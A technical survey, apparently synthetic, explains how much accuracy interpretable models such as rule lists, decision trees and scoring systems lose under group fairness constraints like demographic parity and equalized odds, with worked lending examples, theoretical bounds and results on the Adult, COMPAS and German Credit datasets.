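# The accuracy cost of group fairness constraints in interpretable models, and how it is measured

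## Group fairness, simple models and the cost in question

Group fairness in machine learning is the requirement that a model treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure, for example that it approve loans for men and women at the same rate. An interpretable model is one a person can read and check. A lender deciding on loans, or a court deciding on release before trial, may want both, and then needs to know how many more mistakes the model will make because of the fairness requirement. If accuracy falls by one percentage point, the model makes ten more mistakes per thousand people.

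The demands for group fairness and for readable models have different origins. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage and is tempted to use ethnicity as a stand-in. This would improve the bank's risk predictions but would be illegal, so obeying the law reduces accuracy. The demand for readable models comes in large part from the courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, uses a secret formula, and in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* a defendant challenged its use as a violation of due process. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, point out that equally accurate tools with published formulas exist.

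### What a simple model looks like

A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each path ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. A rule set is unordered and predicts yes for anyone who satisfies at least one of its rules. A scoring system adds up a few small whole numbers and compares the sum with a threshold.

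Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a rule list that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

1. Male and aged 18 to 20: yes.
2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences: yes.
3. More than three prior offences: yes.
4. Anyone else: no.

Every rule before the default predicts yes, so the order makes no difference and the list is also a rule set. A tree can make the same predictions:

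```
More than 3 prior offences?
├─ yes: predict reoffending
└─ no: Aged 18 to 20?
   ├─ yes: Male?
   │  ├─ yes: predict reoffending
   │  └─ no: predict no reoffending
   └─ no: Aged 21 to 23?
      ├─ yes: 2 or 3 prior offences?
      │  ├─ yes: predict reoffending
      │  └─ no: predict no reoffending
      └─ no: predict no reoffending
```

Wang and colleagues trained a scoring system for the same county to predict a new conviction within two years. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger at the current charge, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(2 − score)) turns the total into a probability of 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A court that wants a yes-or-no prediction has to add a cut-off, such as two points.

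Researchers usually measure the simplicity of such models by size, such as the number of leaves in a tree, rules in a list or set, or nonzero coefficients in a scoring system. Rudin, Chen and colleagues justify this in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) by citing the old psychological finding that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two. A small model also makes it easier to spot a typing error in the inputs, or to work out how the prediction would change if one fact about the person changed. COMPAS can take more than 130 inputs, and mistyped inputs have affected real decisions.

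Size is only a stand-in for interpretability, though. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a sparser model is not always more interpretable. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues, from examples in physics, that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary. A short equation for a bending beam, for instance, may predict well without helping a scientist understand why the beam bends. Size is also hard to compare across model types. The Broward model above makes the same predictions whether it is written as a list with three rules and a default or as a tree with six leaves. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, therefore count the parameters a model of any type needs to make one prediction. A full tree with two levels of questions scores 7, logistic regression on the COMPAS data scores 6, and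 a random forest (a vote among 100 large trees) scores 59,126.

### Three measures of disparity

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $G$ for the group, with 1 as the positive label. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, asks for equal rates of positive predictions, so the disparity is

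$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)|.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy this by choosing carefully among applicants in group A and at random in group B, provided the percentages match. Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people whose true label is positive:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)|.$$

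In other words, people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal chances for people whose true label is negative, so both true positive rates and false positive rates must match across groups.

An imaginary lender with 200 applicants shows how the measures come apart. Approval is the positive prediction and repayment the positive label.

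| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

The lender approves 62 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, a demographic parity disparity of 0.17. Of those who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 in group A (0.80) and 35 of 50 in group B (0.70), so the equal opportunity disparity is 0.10. Of those who would not repay, it approves 14 of 40 in group A (0.35) and 10 of 50 in group B (0.20), so the false positive rates differ by 0.15. The lender makes the correct decision for 48 + 26 + 35 + 40 = 149 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 74.5%.

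There are two conventions for measuring equalized odds. Jo and colleagues cap the true positive gap and the false positive gap separately, so the larger one, 0.15, determines whether a model meets the cap. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, add the two gaps, which gives 0.25. Comparing published figures requires knowing which convention each one uses. The sign of a measure can also mislead. Kamiran and Calders subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the favoured group's without taking the absolute value, so a model that reverses the gap gets a negative discrimination score, lower than that of a model with no gap.

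Approving everyone would bring all three disparities to zero, with an accuracy of 55%, since 110 of the 200 would repay. This is the majority rule, a trivial classifier that gives everyone the more common label, and a useful fair model must be more accurate than it. A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates (their shares of positive labels) differ. In that case, any model that satisfies demographic parity must lose some accuracy.

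A group-blind model, one that does not use the sensitive attribute when it predicts, can still produce unequal results across groups because other features can contain the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Wang and colleagues report that on recidivism data, even a model using only age had gaps in false positives and false negatives between Black and white defendants similar to those of COMPAS. Many researchers require group-blind predictions anyway, partly because an organisation may have to defend each decision legally. The Broward rule list is group-blind for race but not for sex.

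### The three recurring datasets

Most published costs for simple models come from a few public datasets. The record counts below are those of Jo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 a year, from 1994 US census data | 30,162 | Sex |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years, Broward County | 6,172 | Race |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit | 1,000 | Age: 25 and under against older |

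The COMPAS dataset is distinct from the COMPAS tool. The news organisation ProPublica published the dataset in 2016 with its investigation of the tool, and researchers use it to train their own models. The positive label is usually reoffending, so a positive prediction harms the person who receives it. Equal opportunity then compares, across groups, how often the model correctly flags people who reoffend. The people it wrongly flags are counted only in the false positive rate.

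Studies prepare the datasets differently. Aïvodji and colleagues kept 5,200 COMPAS records and compared two racial groups, while Jo and colleagues compared four and took the largest gap between any two. Researchers still use the datasets despite known defects in their labels. *Talking Trees* (2025) measured demographic parity and equal opportunity on Adult for decision trees built by a language model. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a fairness-constrained linear model on COMPAS whose accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the best method tested.

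### Penalty and constraint

Training a simple model usually means minimising its error plus a charge for size. Aïvodji and colleagues, for instance, charge 0.001 per rule, so an extra rule has to cut the error by more than a tenth of a percentage point to earn its place. Fairness can enter this problem in two ways. A fairness penalty puts a price on disparity:

$$\min_f \ \text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) + \rho \cdot \text{disparity}(f).$$

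A fairness constraint leaves the objective alone and rules out every model whose disparity exceeds a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\min_f \ \text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{disparity}(f) \le \delta.$$

A constraint lets the user set the maximum disparity and then see how much accuracy is lost, whereas a penalty lets the user set only the weight $\rho$ and see the resulting disparity after training. Suppose the lender can choose among three trees of equal size. The first is the model in the table, with 74.5% accuracy and a demographic parity disparity of 0.17. The second has 73% accuracy and a disparity of 0.10, and the third has 72% and 0.03. A tolerance of 0.10 selects the second tree, and a tolerance of 0.05 selects the third. A penalty weight below about 0.18 selects the first tree and a higher weight selects the third. No weight selects the second,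 because when error is plotted against disparity, it lies above the straight line between the other two. A penalty can therefore miss a model that a lender with a tolerance of 0.10 would want. A constraint guarantees the chosen limit only on the training data.

### Two separate costs

The accuracy cost of fairness is the accuracy of the best unconstrained model minus that of the best model within the tolerance, with both models from the same class:

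$$\text{cost}(\delta) = \max_{f \in F} \text{acc}(f) \; - \max_{f \in F,\ \text{disparity}(f) \le \delta} \text{acc}(f).$$

For the lender's three trees, the accuracy cost is 1.5 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.10 and 2.5 points at 0.05. A figure for this cost means little without the tolerance, the fairness measure and the model class.

The price of interpretability instead holds disparity fixed and changes the model class. It is the accuracy of the best complex model minus that of the best simple model at the same disparity. If a random forest reaches 75% accuracy within the 0.05 tolerance and the lender's best tree reaches 72%, the price is 3 points. People easily confuse this price with the accuracy cost of fairness. If the forest reaches 77% with no fairness limit, someone might compare that with the fair tree's 72% and conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 5 points. But the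 fairness limit lowers the forest's accuracy by only 2 points, and the other 3 are the price of interpretability.

In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues published example rule lists that give an idea of how much accuracy is lost under fairness constraints. On Adult, the unconstrained list had 82.9% accuracy and a demographic parity disparity of 0.091, while the constrained list had 80.1% accuracy, 2.8 points lower, and a disparity of 0.019. On COMPAS, under equalized odds, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 59.1% as the summed disparity fell from 0.217 to 0.048. Their program stopped searching at a memory limit, so better lists may exist, both with and without the constraints.

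Recent figures also vary. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested corrections to the outputs of trained models, most of them complex. On one dataset, the correction cut demographic parity disparity by 96 to 97% for three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting (a sum of many small trees), 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest. Part of each loss comes from a change in what the correction optimises, so fairness alone does not account for the full loss. On COMPAS, no model lost more than 3.5 points.

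In 2023, Jo and colleagues found an average price of interpretability of 4.2 points, using trees at most three questions deep. This is compatible with the view of Rudin and colleagues, who see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but accept that accuracy nearly always suffers from sparsity, above all in extremely small models. Trees of depth three or less are extremely small. The average also covers only the disparity levels that both the trees and the complex models reached. The trees often got below 0.05 but the complex models rarely did, so the two could rarely be compared at those levels.

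### From discrimination-aware data mining to exact search

Both definitions refer to the best model in a class, and for years nobody could be sure of having found it. Kamiran and Calders trace discrimination-aware classification, as the problem was then known, to papers from 2009. The first methods cleaned the training data. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) built the fairness requirement into the tree learner by changing how it selected splits and then relabelling some leaves. They reported "only little loss in accuracy".

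Learners of that period were greedy, meaning that they chose the best next split and never went back to change a bad one. Rudin and colleagues show that this can lower accuracy. On a small benchmark, a greedy tree with 16 leaves scored 69.4% on test data, while an optimised tree with 9 leaves scored 73.2%. When a greedy learner loses accuracy under a fairness requirement, no one can tell how much of the loss comes from the requirement and how much from the greedy search.

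Scoring systems moved away from such heuristics early, and *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) applied an optimisation method to six recidivism problems. In 2017 Angelino and colleagues published an algorithm that finds the best rule list on the training data and proves that no better one exists, typically within about ten minutes. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues added fairness to exact search for rule lists, and *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees* (2019) did so for trees, using a penalty. Jo and colleagues later compared their optimised trees with the 2010 method, using the same groups and disparity limits, and found that the optimised trees were consistently more accurate on unseen data. Greedy search therefore caused some of the accuracy loss in the earlier fair trees.

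## What the groups' base rates make unavoidable

An analyst can work out part of the accuracy loss before training a model. If the groups' base rates differ, a lender that approves both groups at the same rate must make some mistakes, and the gap between the base rates sets a minimum for them. This minimum is the same for a three-leaf decision tree as for a large neural network.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports base-rate gaps of 19.9 percentage points between men and women on Adult and 13.2 points between Black and white defendants on COMPAS. In a 2018 census survey of incomes in California, the gap between white and non-white respondents is 8.6 points.

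### A minimum for the two error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the basic result. Take one group with base rate $b$, approval rate $r$ and error rate $e$. The approval rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes. Each wrong approval pushes it up and each wrong refusal pushes it down, and since the two kinds partly cancel, the difference between $r$ and $b$ cannot exceed the share of people the model gets wrong:

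$$|r - b| \le e.$$

Under exact demographic parity both groups have the same approval rate $r$. The distance from one base rate to the other is then at most the distance from the first to $r$ plus the distance from $r$ to the second:

$$|b_A - b_B| \;\le\; |b_A - r| + |r - b_B| \;\le\; e_A + e_B.$$

So the two groups' error rates sum to at least the base-rate gap, and at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. On Adult, any model with exact parity between men and women misclassifies nearly 10% of at least one group. Zhao and Gordon studied neural networks that try to remove group information from the data, but their proof assumes nothing about the model. No tighter bound holds in general. If everyone in group A has a positive label and everyone in group B a negative one, the gap is 100 points, and approving everyone gives error rates of 0% and 100%, which sum to exactly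 the gap.

If the lender only needs to keep the disparity within a tolerance δ, the minimum for the sum falls by δ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses the result in this form, subtracting the model's remaining gap in approval rates.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates under parity, so the base-rate gap does not measure how much parity raises error. The imaginary lender of the first section had base rates of 60% and 50%, so under parity its error rates must sum to at least 10 points. Its error rates of 26% and 25% already summed to 51 points without a fairness constraint, so the bound does not show whether parity would raise them. The same is true of COMPAS, where the minimum is 13.2 points. The unconstrained rule list of Aïvodji and colleagues was wrong about 31.9% of people, and two groups with that average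 error have error rates that sum to at least 31.9 points.

### The floor for a perfect predictor

For a model that starts with no errors, the minimum error and the increase in error are the same number. Write $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the groups' shares of the population. The overall error is $w_A e_A + w_B e_B$, which is at least the smaller share times the sum of the two error rates, and so

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \min(w_A, w_B)\,\big(|b_A - b_B| - \delta\big).$$

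When the tolerance is larger than the gap, the floor is zero.

Suppose the lender has 900 applicants, 600 in group A and 300 in group B, and that 30% of group A and 10% of group B would repay. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve exactly those 180 people in group A and 30 in group B. To reach parity by changing only group B's approvals, the lender has to approve 60 more people who would not repay, or 6.7% of all applicants. To reach parity by changing only group A's approvals, it has to reject 120 people who would have repaid, or 13.3% of all applicants. Changing both groups' approvals gives an error rate between these two. The smallest possible loss of accuracy therefore comes from making every change in the smaller group, and it equals that group's share of applicants times the gap in repayment rates, which is one third of 20 points, or 6.7 points. With a tolerance of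 0.05, group B's approval rate only has to reach 25%, which takes 45 wrong approvals and lowers accuracy by 5 points.

All the mistakes then fall on one group. In the example, the lender is wrong about 20% of group B and nobody in group A. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can look small even when the error for a minority group is large. If group B were 5% of applicants, the floor on overall error would be one percentage point, but the lender would still be wrong about 20% of that group. Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In a recidivism model, where a positive prediction harms the person, the way to reach parity with the fewest mistakes may be to flag people in the smaller group who would not have reoffended.

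### Why an imperfect model can lose less

Real lenders cannot foresee who will repay. The best they can have is a probability for each applicant, written η. Suppose that the features sort the same 900 applicants into three bands:

| Chance of repaying (η) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 15 |
| 40% | 150 | 45 |
| 0% | 300 | 240 |

The base rates are still 30% and 10%. The most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance is above one half, which is 25% of group A and 5% of group B. It makes 111 errors on average, a rate of 12.3%.

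Approving a person with probability η of repaying is wrong with probability 1 − η, and refusing that person is wrong with probability η. Changing the better decision to the worse one therefore adds |2η − 1| expected errors. The increase is 0 when the probability of repaying is 50%, 0.2 at 40%, 0.6 at 80%, and 1 when the outcome is certain. Changing decisions for people near the 50% threshold adds few errors, but a perfect predictor has no one near the threshold because every outcome is certain.

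The lender needs 60 more approvals in group B to reach parity. The first 45 go to the people with a 40% chance, which adds 9 expected errors. The last 15 have to go to the people with no chance, which adds 15. The 24 additional errors lower accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the perfect predictor. At a tolerance of 0.05, the first 45 approvals are enough, and accuracy falls by 1 point, compared with 5 for the perfect predictor. The imperfect lender still has a higher error rate under exact parity, 15.0% against 6.7%, but it would make most of those errors without the constraint.

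An imperfect model can also lose more accuracy than the floor. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people both have base rates of 60%. In the first, everyone has a 60% chance of repaying. In the second, 60 people are certain to repay and 40 are certain to default. The most accurate rule approves all of the first group and 60 of the second, a disparity of 0.40. The way to close this gap with the fewest added errors is to refuse 40 people in the first group. Each refusal adds 0.2 expected errors, for a total of 8, which lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. The floor is zero here because the base rates are equal, but an imperfect model has to correct the gap in its own approval rates, which can be wider or narrower than the gap in base rates.

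### The best fair classifier shifts each group's threshold

Sorting people by what it costs to move them leads to the most accurate classifier possible under a parity constraint. One approval changes the approval rate more in a small group than in a large one, so closing the disparity by one point takes fewer people in the small group. If the people at the threshold have probability η, the cost per unit of disparity is the group's share times |2η − 1|. As long as this cost differs between the groups, the lender can save errors by making more of the changes where they are cheaper. At the optimum the costs are equal, and the two thresholds are

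$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2w_A} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2w_B},$$

where group A is the one with the higher approval rate and $t$ is a single number that grows as the tolerance shrinks. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, proved that this is the form of every optimal classifier under demographic parity and tied $t$ directly to the tolerance. (The three have since largely replaced the report with a longer paper.) Because the disparity never grows as $t$ rises, a simple one-dimensional search finds the right value.

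In the example with 900 applicants, a tolerance of 0.05 requires a threshold of 40% for group B, which makes $t$ about 0.067. Group A's threshold rises from 50% to 55%, but nobody in group A has a chance in that range, so none of its decisions change. Exact parity lowers group B's threshold to zero and raises group A's to 75%, which again affects nobody in group A.

At exact parity the lender must also approve 15 of the 240 people in group B's lowest band and refuse the other 225, although they all look the same to the lender. Zeng and colleagues handle such ties by randomising. This matters for small trees because, without randomisation, a tree gives everyone in a leaf the same decision. A tree whose leaves are these bands, split by group, therefore needs either randomisation or another useful split to reach exact parity.

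Equal opportunity leads to a different shift. Here a new approval helps only if the person would repay, so someone with probability η closes the gap in true positive rates in proportion to η, and the cost per unit is proportional to |2η − 1| / η. At a 40% chance, each additional repayer approved costs half an error. At 5% it costs 18 errors. The optimal thresholds are

$$\frac{1}{2 - t/q_A} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2 + t/q_B},$$

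where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, and group A is now the one with the higher true positive rate. The rule almost never reaches down to people with very low chances, whereas demographic parity may require it.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds whatever the base rates are, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. Zhao and colleagues show how this fits with the earlier bound. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), a group with base rate $b$ has the approval rate

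$$r = \text{FPR} + b\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

and the approval rates differ by the base-rate gap times |TPR − FPR|. For a perfect predictor this is the whole gap. Subtracting it from the minimum for the two error rates leaves zero.

When prediction is imperfect, satisfying these two measures can also reduce accuracy. The most accurate rule for the 900 applicants approves 120 of the 180 repayers in group A (67%) and 12 of the 30 in group B (40%). To equalise these rates, the lender approves 20 of the 45 people in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. On average, this approves eight more repayers but adds four errors overall, which lowers accuracy by 0.4 of a point. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which after this change are still 7.1% in group A and 5.6% in group B. The way to close that gap with the fewest extra errors is to approve about four people in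 group B who are certain to default, which brings the total loss to 0.9 of a point.

This repair leaves group A's decisions unchanged. Group A's outcomes are harder to predict, so the lender deliberately makes worse decisions about group B to match group A's error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola found the same pattern in real data. They measured how well a decision separates the two outcomes by TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a coin toss. The best values that a threshold on their models' scores could reach in the two groups were 0.63 and 0.73 on Adult, 0.37 and 0.31 on COMPAS, and 0.644 and 0.636 on the Californian data. In all 30 random splits, ten per dataset, the best value under exactly equal error rates was the lower of the two groups' values, so the group that was harder to predict lost nothing.

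The share of the higher value that remains under the constraint reflects how differently predictable the groups are. It was 83% on COMPAS and 99% on the Californian data. Matsui Smola and Smola had expected it to measure how much accuracy is lost by equalizing error rates, but they list this among their predictions that failed. An analyst can still check in advance whether a model predicts one group much better than the other. If it does, equalized odds will probably reduce accuracy considerably, even when the base rates are close.

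### Equal error rates and parity together

Some organisations want equalized odds and demographic parity at once. *The Pokémon Theorem*, whose main argument is that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, contains a bound for this case. Let $p$ be the share of positive labels in the whole population, and let Δ be the gap in approval rates. For any model that satisfies equalized odds exactly,

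$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \min(p,\, 1-p)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{|b_A - b_B|}\right).$$

The proof starts from the formula for approval rates above, which gives Δ = |b_A − b_B| · |TPR − FPR|, so the fraction in the bound equals |TPR − FPR|. The error is $p(1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, and replacing both weights with the smaller one cannot increase it. The result, min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − TPR + FPR), is at least min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − |TPR − FPR|).

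The factor min(p, 1 − p) is the error of the majority rule, which gives everyone the more common answer. If the lender demands exact parity too, Δ is zero and the model can be no more accurate than that rule. Among the 900 applicants, 23.3% would repay, so refusing everyone is wrong 23.3% of the time, and no model that meets both requirements can do better. If the lender allows a gap of 0.05 in approval rates, the error must still be at least three quarters of 23.3%, or 17.5%, even if the lender could foresee every outcome.

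Allowing some tolerance on both requirements loosens the limit. Matsui Smola and Smola show that TPR − FPR in either group cannot exceed the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR, all divided by the base-rate gap. If a user allows 0.05 for each requirement, TPR − FPR on Adult can be at most 0.50, well below the 0.63 and 0.73 that their models reached without constraints, so the user must give up some predictive power. On COMPAS the limit is 0.76, about twice what any threshold rule on their scores achieved, so it excludes none of those rules. Poor prediction and a smaller base-rate gap both make the combined requirement easier to meet.

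### When the features also predict the group

So far the lender has known each applicant's group and could treat the groups differently. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also worked out the best rule for a model that sees only the other features. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to group A, the group with the higher approval rate. Under demographic parity, the best rule approves when

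$$\eta(x) \;>\; \frac{1}{2} + s\,\big(g(x) - w_A\big),$$

where $s$ grows as the constraint tightens. The threshold rises for people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group A, and falls for people who look more like group B. The accuracy cost is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the population, counting only the people whose decision changes and zero for everyone else.

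Menon and Williamson conclude that the loss in accuracy depends on how closely η and $g$ are aligned, that is, on whether the features that predict the label also predict the group. If the people likely to repay are spread evenly across the groups, the unconstrained rule may already meet the tolerance, in which case the constraint does not reduce accuracy. If the features barely predict the group, there is also little disparity to remove. The loss is large when a person who looks certain to repay also looks certain to belong to group A.

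They illustrate this with a single feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when $x$ is above 0, and a person belongs to group A when $x$ is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0, the label and the group coincide, so the base-rate gap is 100 points. Each group is half the population, and the floor formula gives an accuracy loss of 50 points. Moving the cut-off to 0.5 reduces group A to a quarter of the population and the gap to 67 points, which lowers the loss to 16.7 points.

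A group-blind model can never beat the best model that uses the group, because a model with access to the group is free to ignore it. How much worse it does depends on the features. Suppose the lender sees only which band each of the 900 applicants is in. The best unconstrained rule is unaffected, since people in a band have the same chance of repaying in both groups. The constrained rules are affected a great deal. This table gives the lowest possible error under each requirement, with the accuracy cost in percentage points in brackets, and allows the lender to decide by lottery within a band:

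| Requirement | Lender uses the group | Group-blind lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Demographic parity, δ = 0.05 | 13.3% (1.0) | 20.6% (8.3) |
| Demographic parity, exact | 15.0% (2.7) | 23.3% (11.0) |
| Equal opportunity, exact | 12.8% (0.4) | 16.7% (4.3) |
| Equalized odds, exact | 13.3% (0.9) | 23.3% (11.0) |

Under exact parity the group-blind lender can do no better than refuse everyone, because group A makes up 91% of the top band and 56% of the bottom band. Every approval in the top band widens the disparity, and the lender can offset this only by approving large numbers of people who are certain to default, most of whom are also in group A. Even equal opportunity causes a loss ten times as large as before, because the lender can no longer approve 20 selected people in group B and has to approve the whole middle band in both groups.

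The example is deliberately harsh because the lender sees only the bands. If another feature identified the group almost perfectly, a group-blind model could use it as a substitute and come close to the results in the first column. Under Menon and Williamson's formula, when $g(x)$ is always 0 or 1, the shift takes only two values and the rule reduces to one threshold per group. Removing the sensitive attribute therefore reduces accuracy least where the other features already identify the group, which is also where removing it does least to keep the group from affecting the decision. A tree can make the same substitution by splitting on a proxy for the group and treating the two branches differently.

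Removing the group attribute can also make the unconstrained model less accurate. A group-blind model can then lose little accuracy under a fairness constraint because it was less accurate to begin with. A published accuracy cost should therefore include the unconstrained model's accuracy and say whether the model used the group attribute.

Menon and Williamson tried the formula on German Credit in 2017. They trained one logistic regression to predict credit quality and another to predict whether a person was over 25, then combined the two. On test data, the combined model did broadly as well as a method that builds the constraint into training, and its error, averaged over the two labels, was lower when they required more fairness. They could change the tolerance without retraining either model.

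### Estimating the best possible curve

Every limit in this section depends on probabilities that nobody observes directly. A dataset records whether a person repaid, and the probability of repayment has to come from somewhere else. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, published a method that needs only two things for each person: the group and a soft label, meaning an estimate of η. The method does not use the features and trains no fair model. It covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, and works as follows:

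1. Split the people at random into two parts. Use the first part to estimate each group's share and base rate.
2. Start with no shift, so that both thresholds are one half. Use the second part to estimate the error and the disparity. If the disparity is within the tolerance, fairness costs nothing and the search ends.
3. Otherwise choose a value of $t$ halfway between zero and its largest useful value. For demographic parity the largest useful value is the share of the bigger group. For equal opportunity it is the larger of $q_A$ and $q_B$.
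4. Compute the two thresholds from the first part of the data, and the error and disparity they produce from the second.
5. If the disparity is still too large, search the upper half of the range for $t$. If the correction has gone too far, search the lower half. Repeat until the disparity is within the tolerance or the range is very small.

Each value of $t$ gives one point, and the points trace the lowest error any classifier could reach at each level of disparity. The error estimate doesn't use true labels. Approving a person with soft label η adds 1 − η to the expected errors, and refusing them adds η. For the 900 applicants, this gives 33 expected errors in the top band and 78 in the middle one, for the same total of 111 as before.

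Step 5 of the algorithm, as printed in the paper, moves the search in the opposite direction to the one implied by the paper's lemma that the disparity falls as $t$ rises. Anyone who implements the method should check that step against the mathematics.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. The first was synthetic, with known probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each image, so the share who chose a label can serve as its probability. Since the images have no demographic groups, the researchers split the image classes one way to define the label and another way to define the group. The third was Adult, where the soft labels came from a logistic regression. They compared the estimated curve with the results of four existing methods, averaged over five runs.

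The estimated curve lay below the error of three of the four methods and varied least from run to run. The exception was MIFPO, which also estimates a limit from predicted probabilities and whose reported errors under demographic parity were below the curve in almost all cases. Sharma and colleagues argue that MIFPO optimises a different quantity, which is not guaranteed to match the true limit. Several of the fair learning methods also had errors well above the curve when the fairness requirement was too loose to matter, so some of the accuracy they lose is unrelated to fairness.

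The synthetic results are the most convincing because the true probabilities are known. On Adult, a logistic regression estimates them, and the curve is only as accurate as those estimates. If the regression is overconfident and gives an 80% chance to people who repay 60% of the time, the estimated error is too low and the curve shows an accuracy that no model can reach. If the regression misses a pattern in the data, a better model can beat the curve. Matsui Smola and Smola had a similar problem with their own frontier of predictive power against unfairness, which they computed from the scores of boosted trees or a neural network. They predicted that no method would exceed it on unseen data, but on the Californian data one method did at the four tightest tolerances.

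The method further assumes that the lender may use group membership, so its curve is too optimistic for a group-blind model. Its guarantees hold for exact soft labels and for values of $t$ fixed in advance, but the search chooses $t$ from the data. It also assumes that the probabilities vary smoothly, so the leaf proportions of a small tree are a poor source of soft labels, even for judging that tree, because they take only a handful of values. Small groups and large shifts require more data, because the thresholds depend on estimated group shares.

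The curve shows how much a simple model's accuracy could still improve at a given disparity, but it does not limit how much accuracy the model loses to the fairness constraint. Suppose a small tree is wrong about 14% of the 900 applicants without a constraint and 15.5% under exact parity. The lowest possible error rates are 12.3% and 15.0%, so the tree is less accurate than the best possible classifier in both cases. But the tree loses only 1.5 points to the constraint, while the best possible classifier loses 2.7.

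## Training decision trees under a fairness constraint

The best fair classifier can switch people from refusal to approval a few at a time, starting with those whose outcome is least certain. A decision tree gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, so it has to switch whole leaves. How much accuracy a small tree loses under a fairness constraint therefore depends on how the training method chooses the splits, because the splits determine who shares a leaf. Greedy methods choose splits one at a time and finish in seconds. Exact methods search all trees up to a given size, which took hours until 2022 and now often takes seconds.

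### Splits that take the sensitive attribute into account

A standard tree learner picks the split that best separates positive labels from negative ones. A common score for how mixed a set of people is, the Gini index, is

$$1 - (f_+^2 + f_-^2),$$

where $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the shares of positive and negative labels. It is 0 when everyone has the same label and 0.5 for an even mix. The gain from a split is the index before the split minus the average index of the two branches, weighted by their size.

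In 2010 Kamiran and colleagues added a second gain to this criterion. The gain for the class label, IGC, measures how well a split separates the classes, and the gain for the sensitive attribute, IGS, measures how well it separates the groups. If the label is income and the sensitive attribute is sex, a split with a high IGC and a low IGS separates high earners from low earners without separating men from women, so the natural choice is to maximise IGC − IGS.

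In 2013 Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, illustrated the problem with ten people. Four of the five men have a high income, but only two of the five women do. Two of the possible splits have these gains:

| Split | IGC | IGS | IGC − IGS | IGC + IGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Native or non-native | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

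Splitting on native origin gives no gain for sex because each branch contains as many men as women. The tree splits on native origin if the criterion is the difference of the two gains, and on sex if it is their sum.

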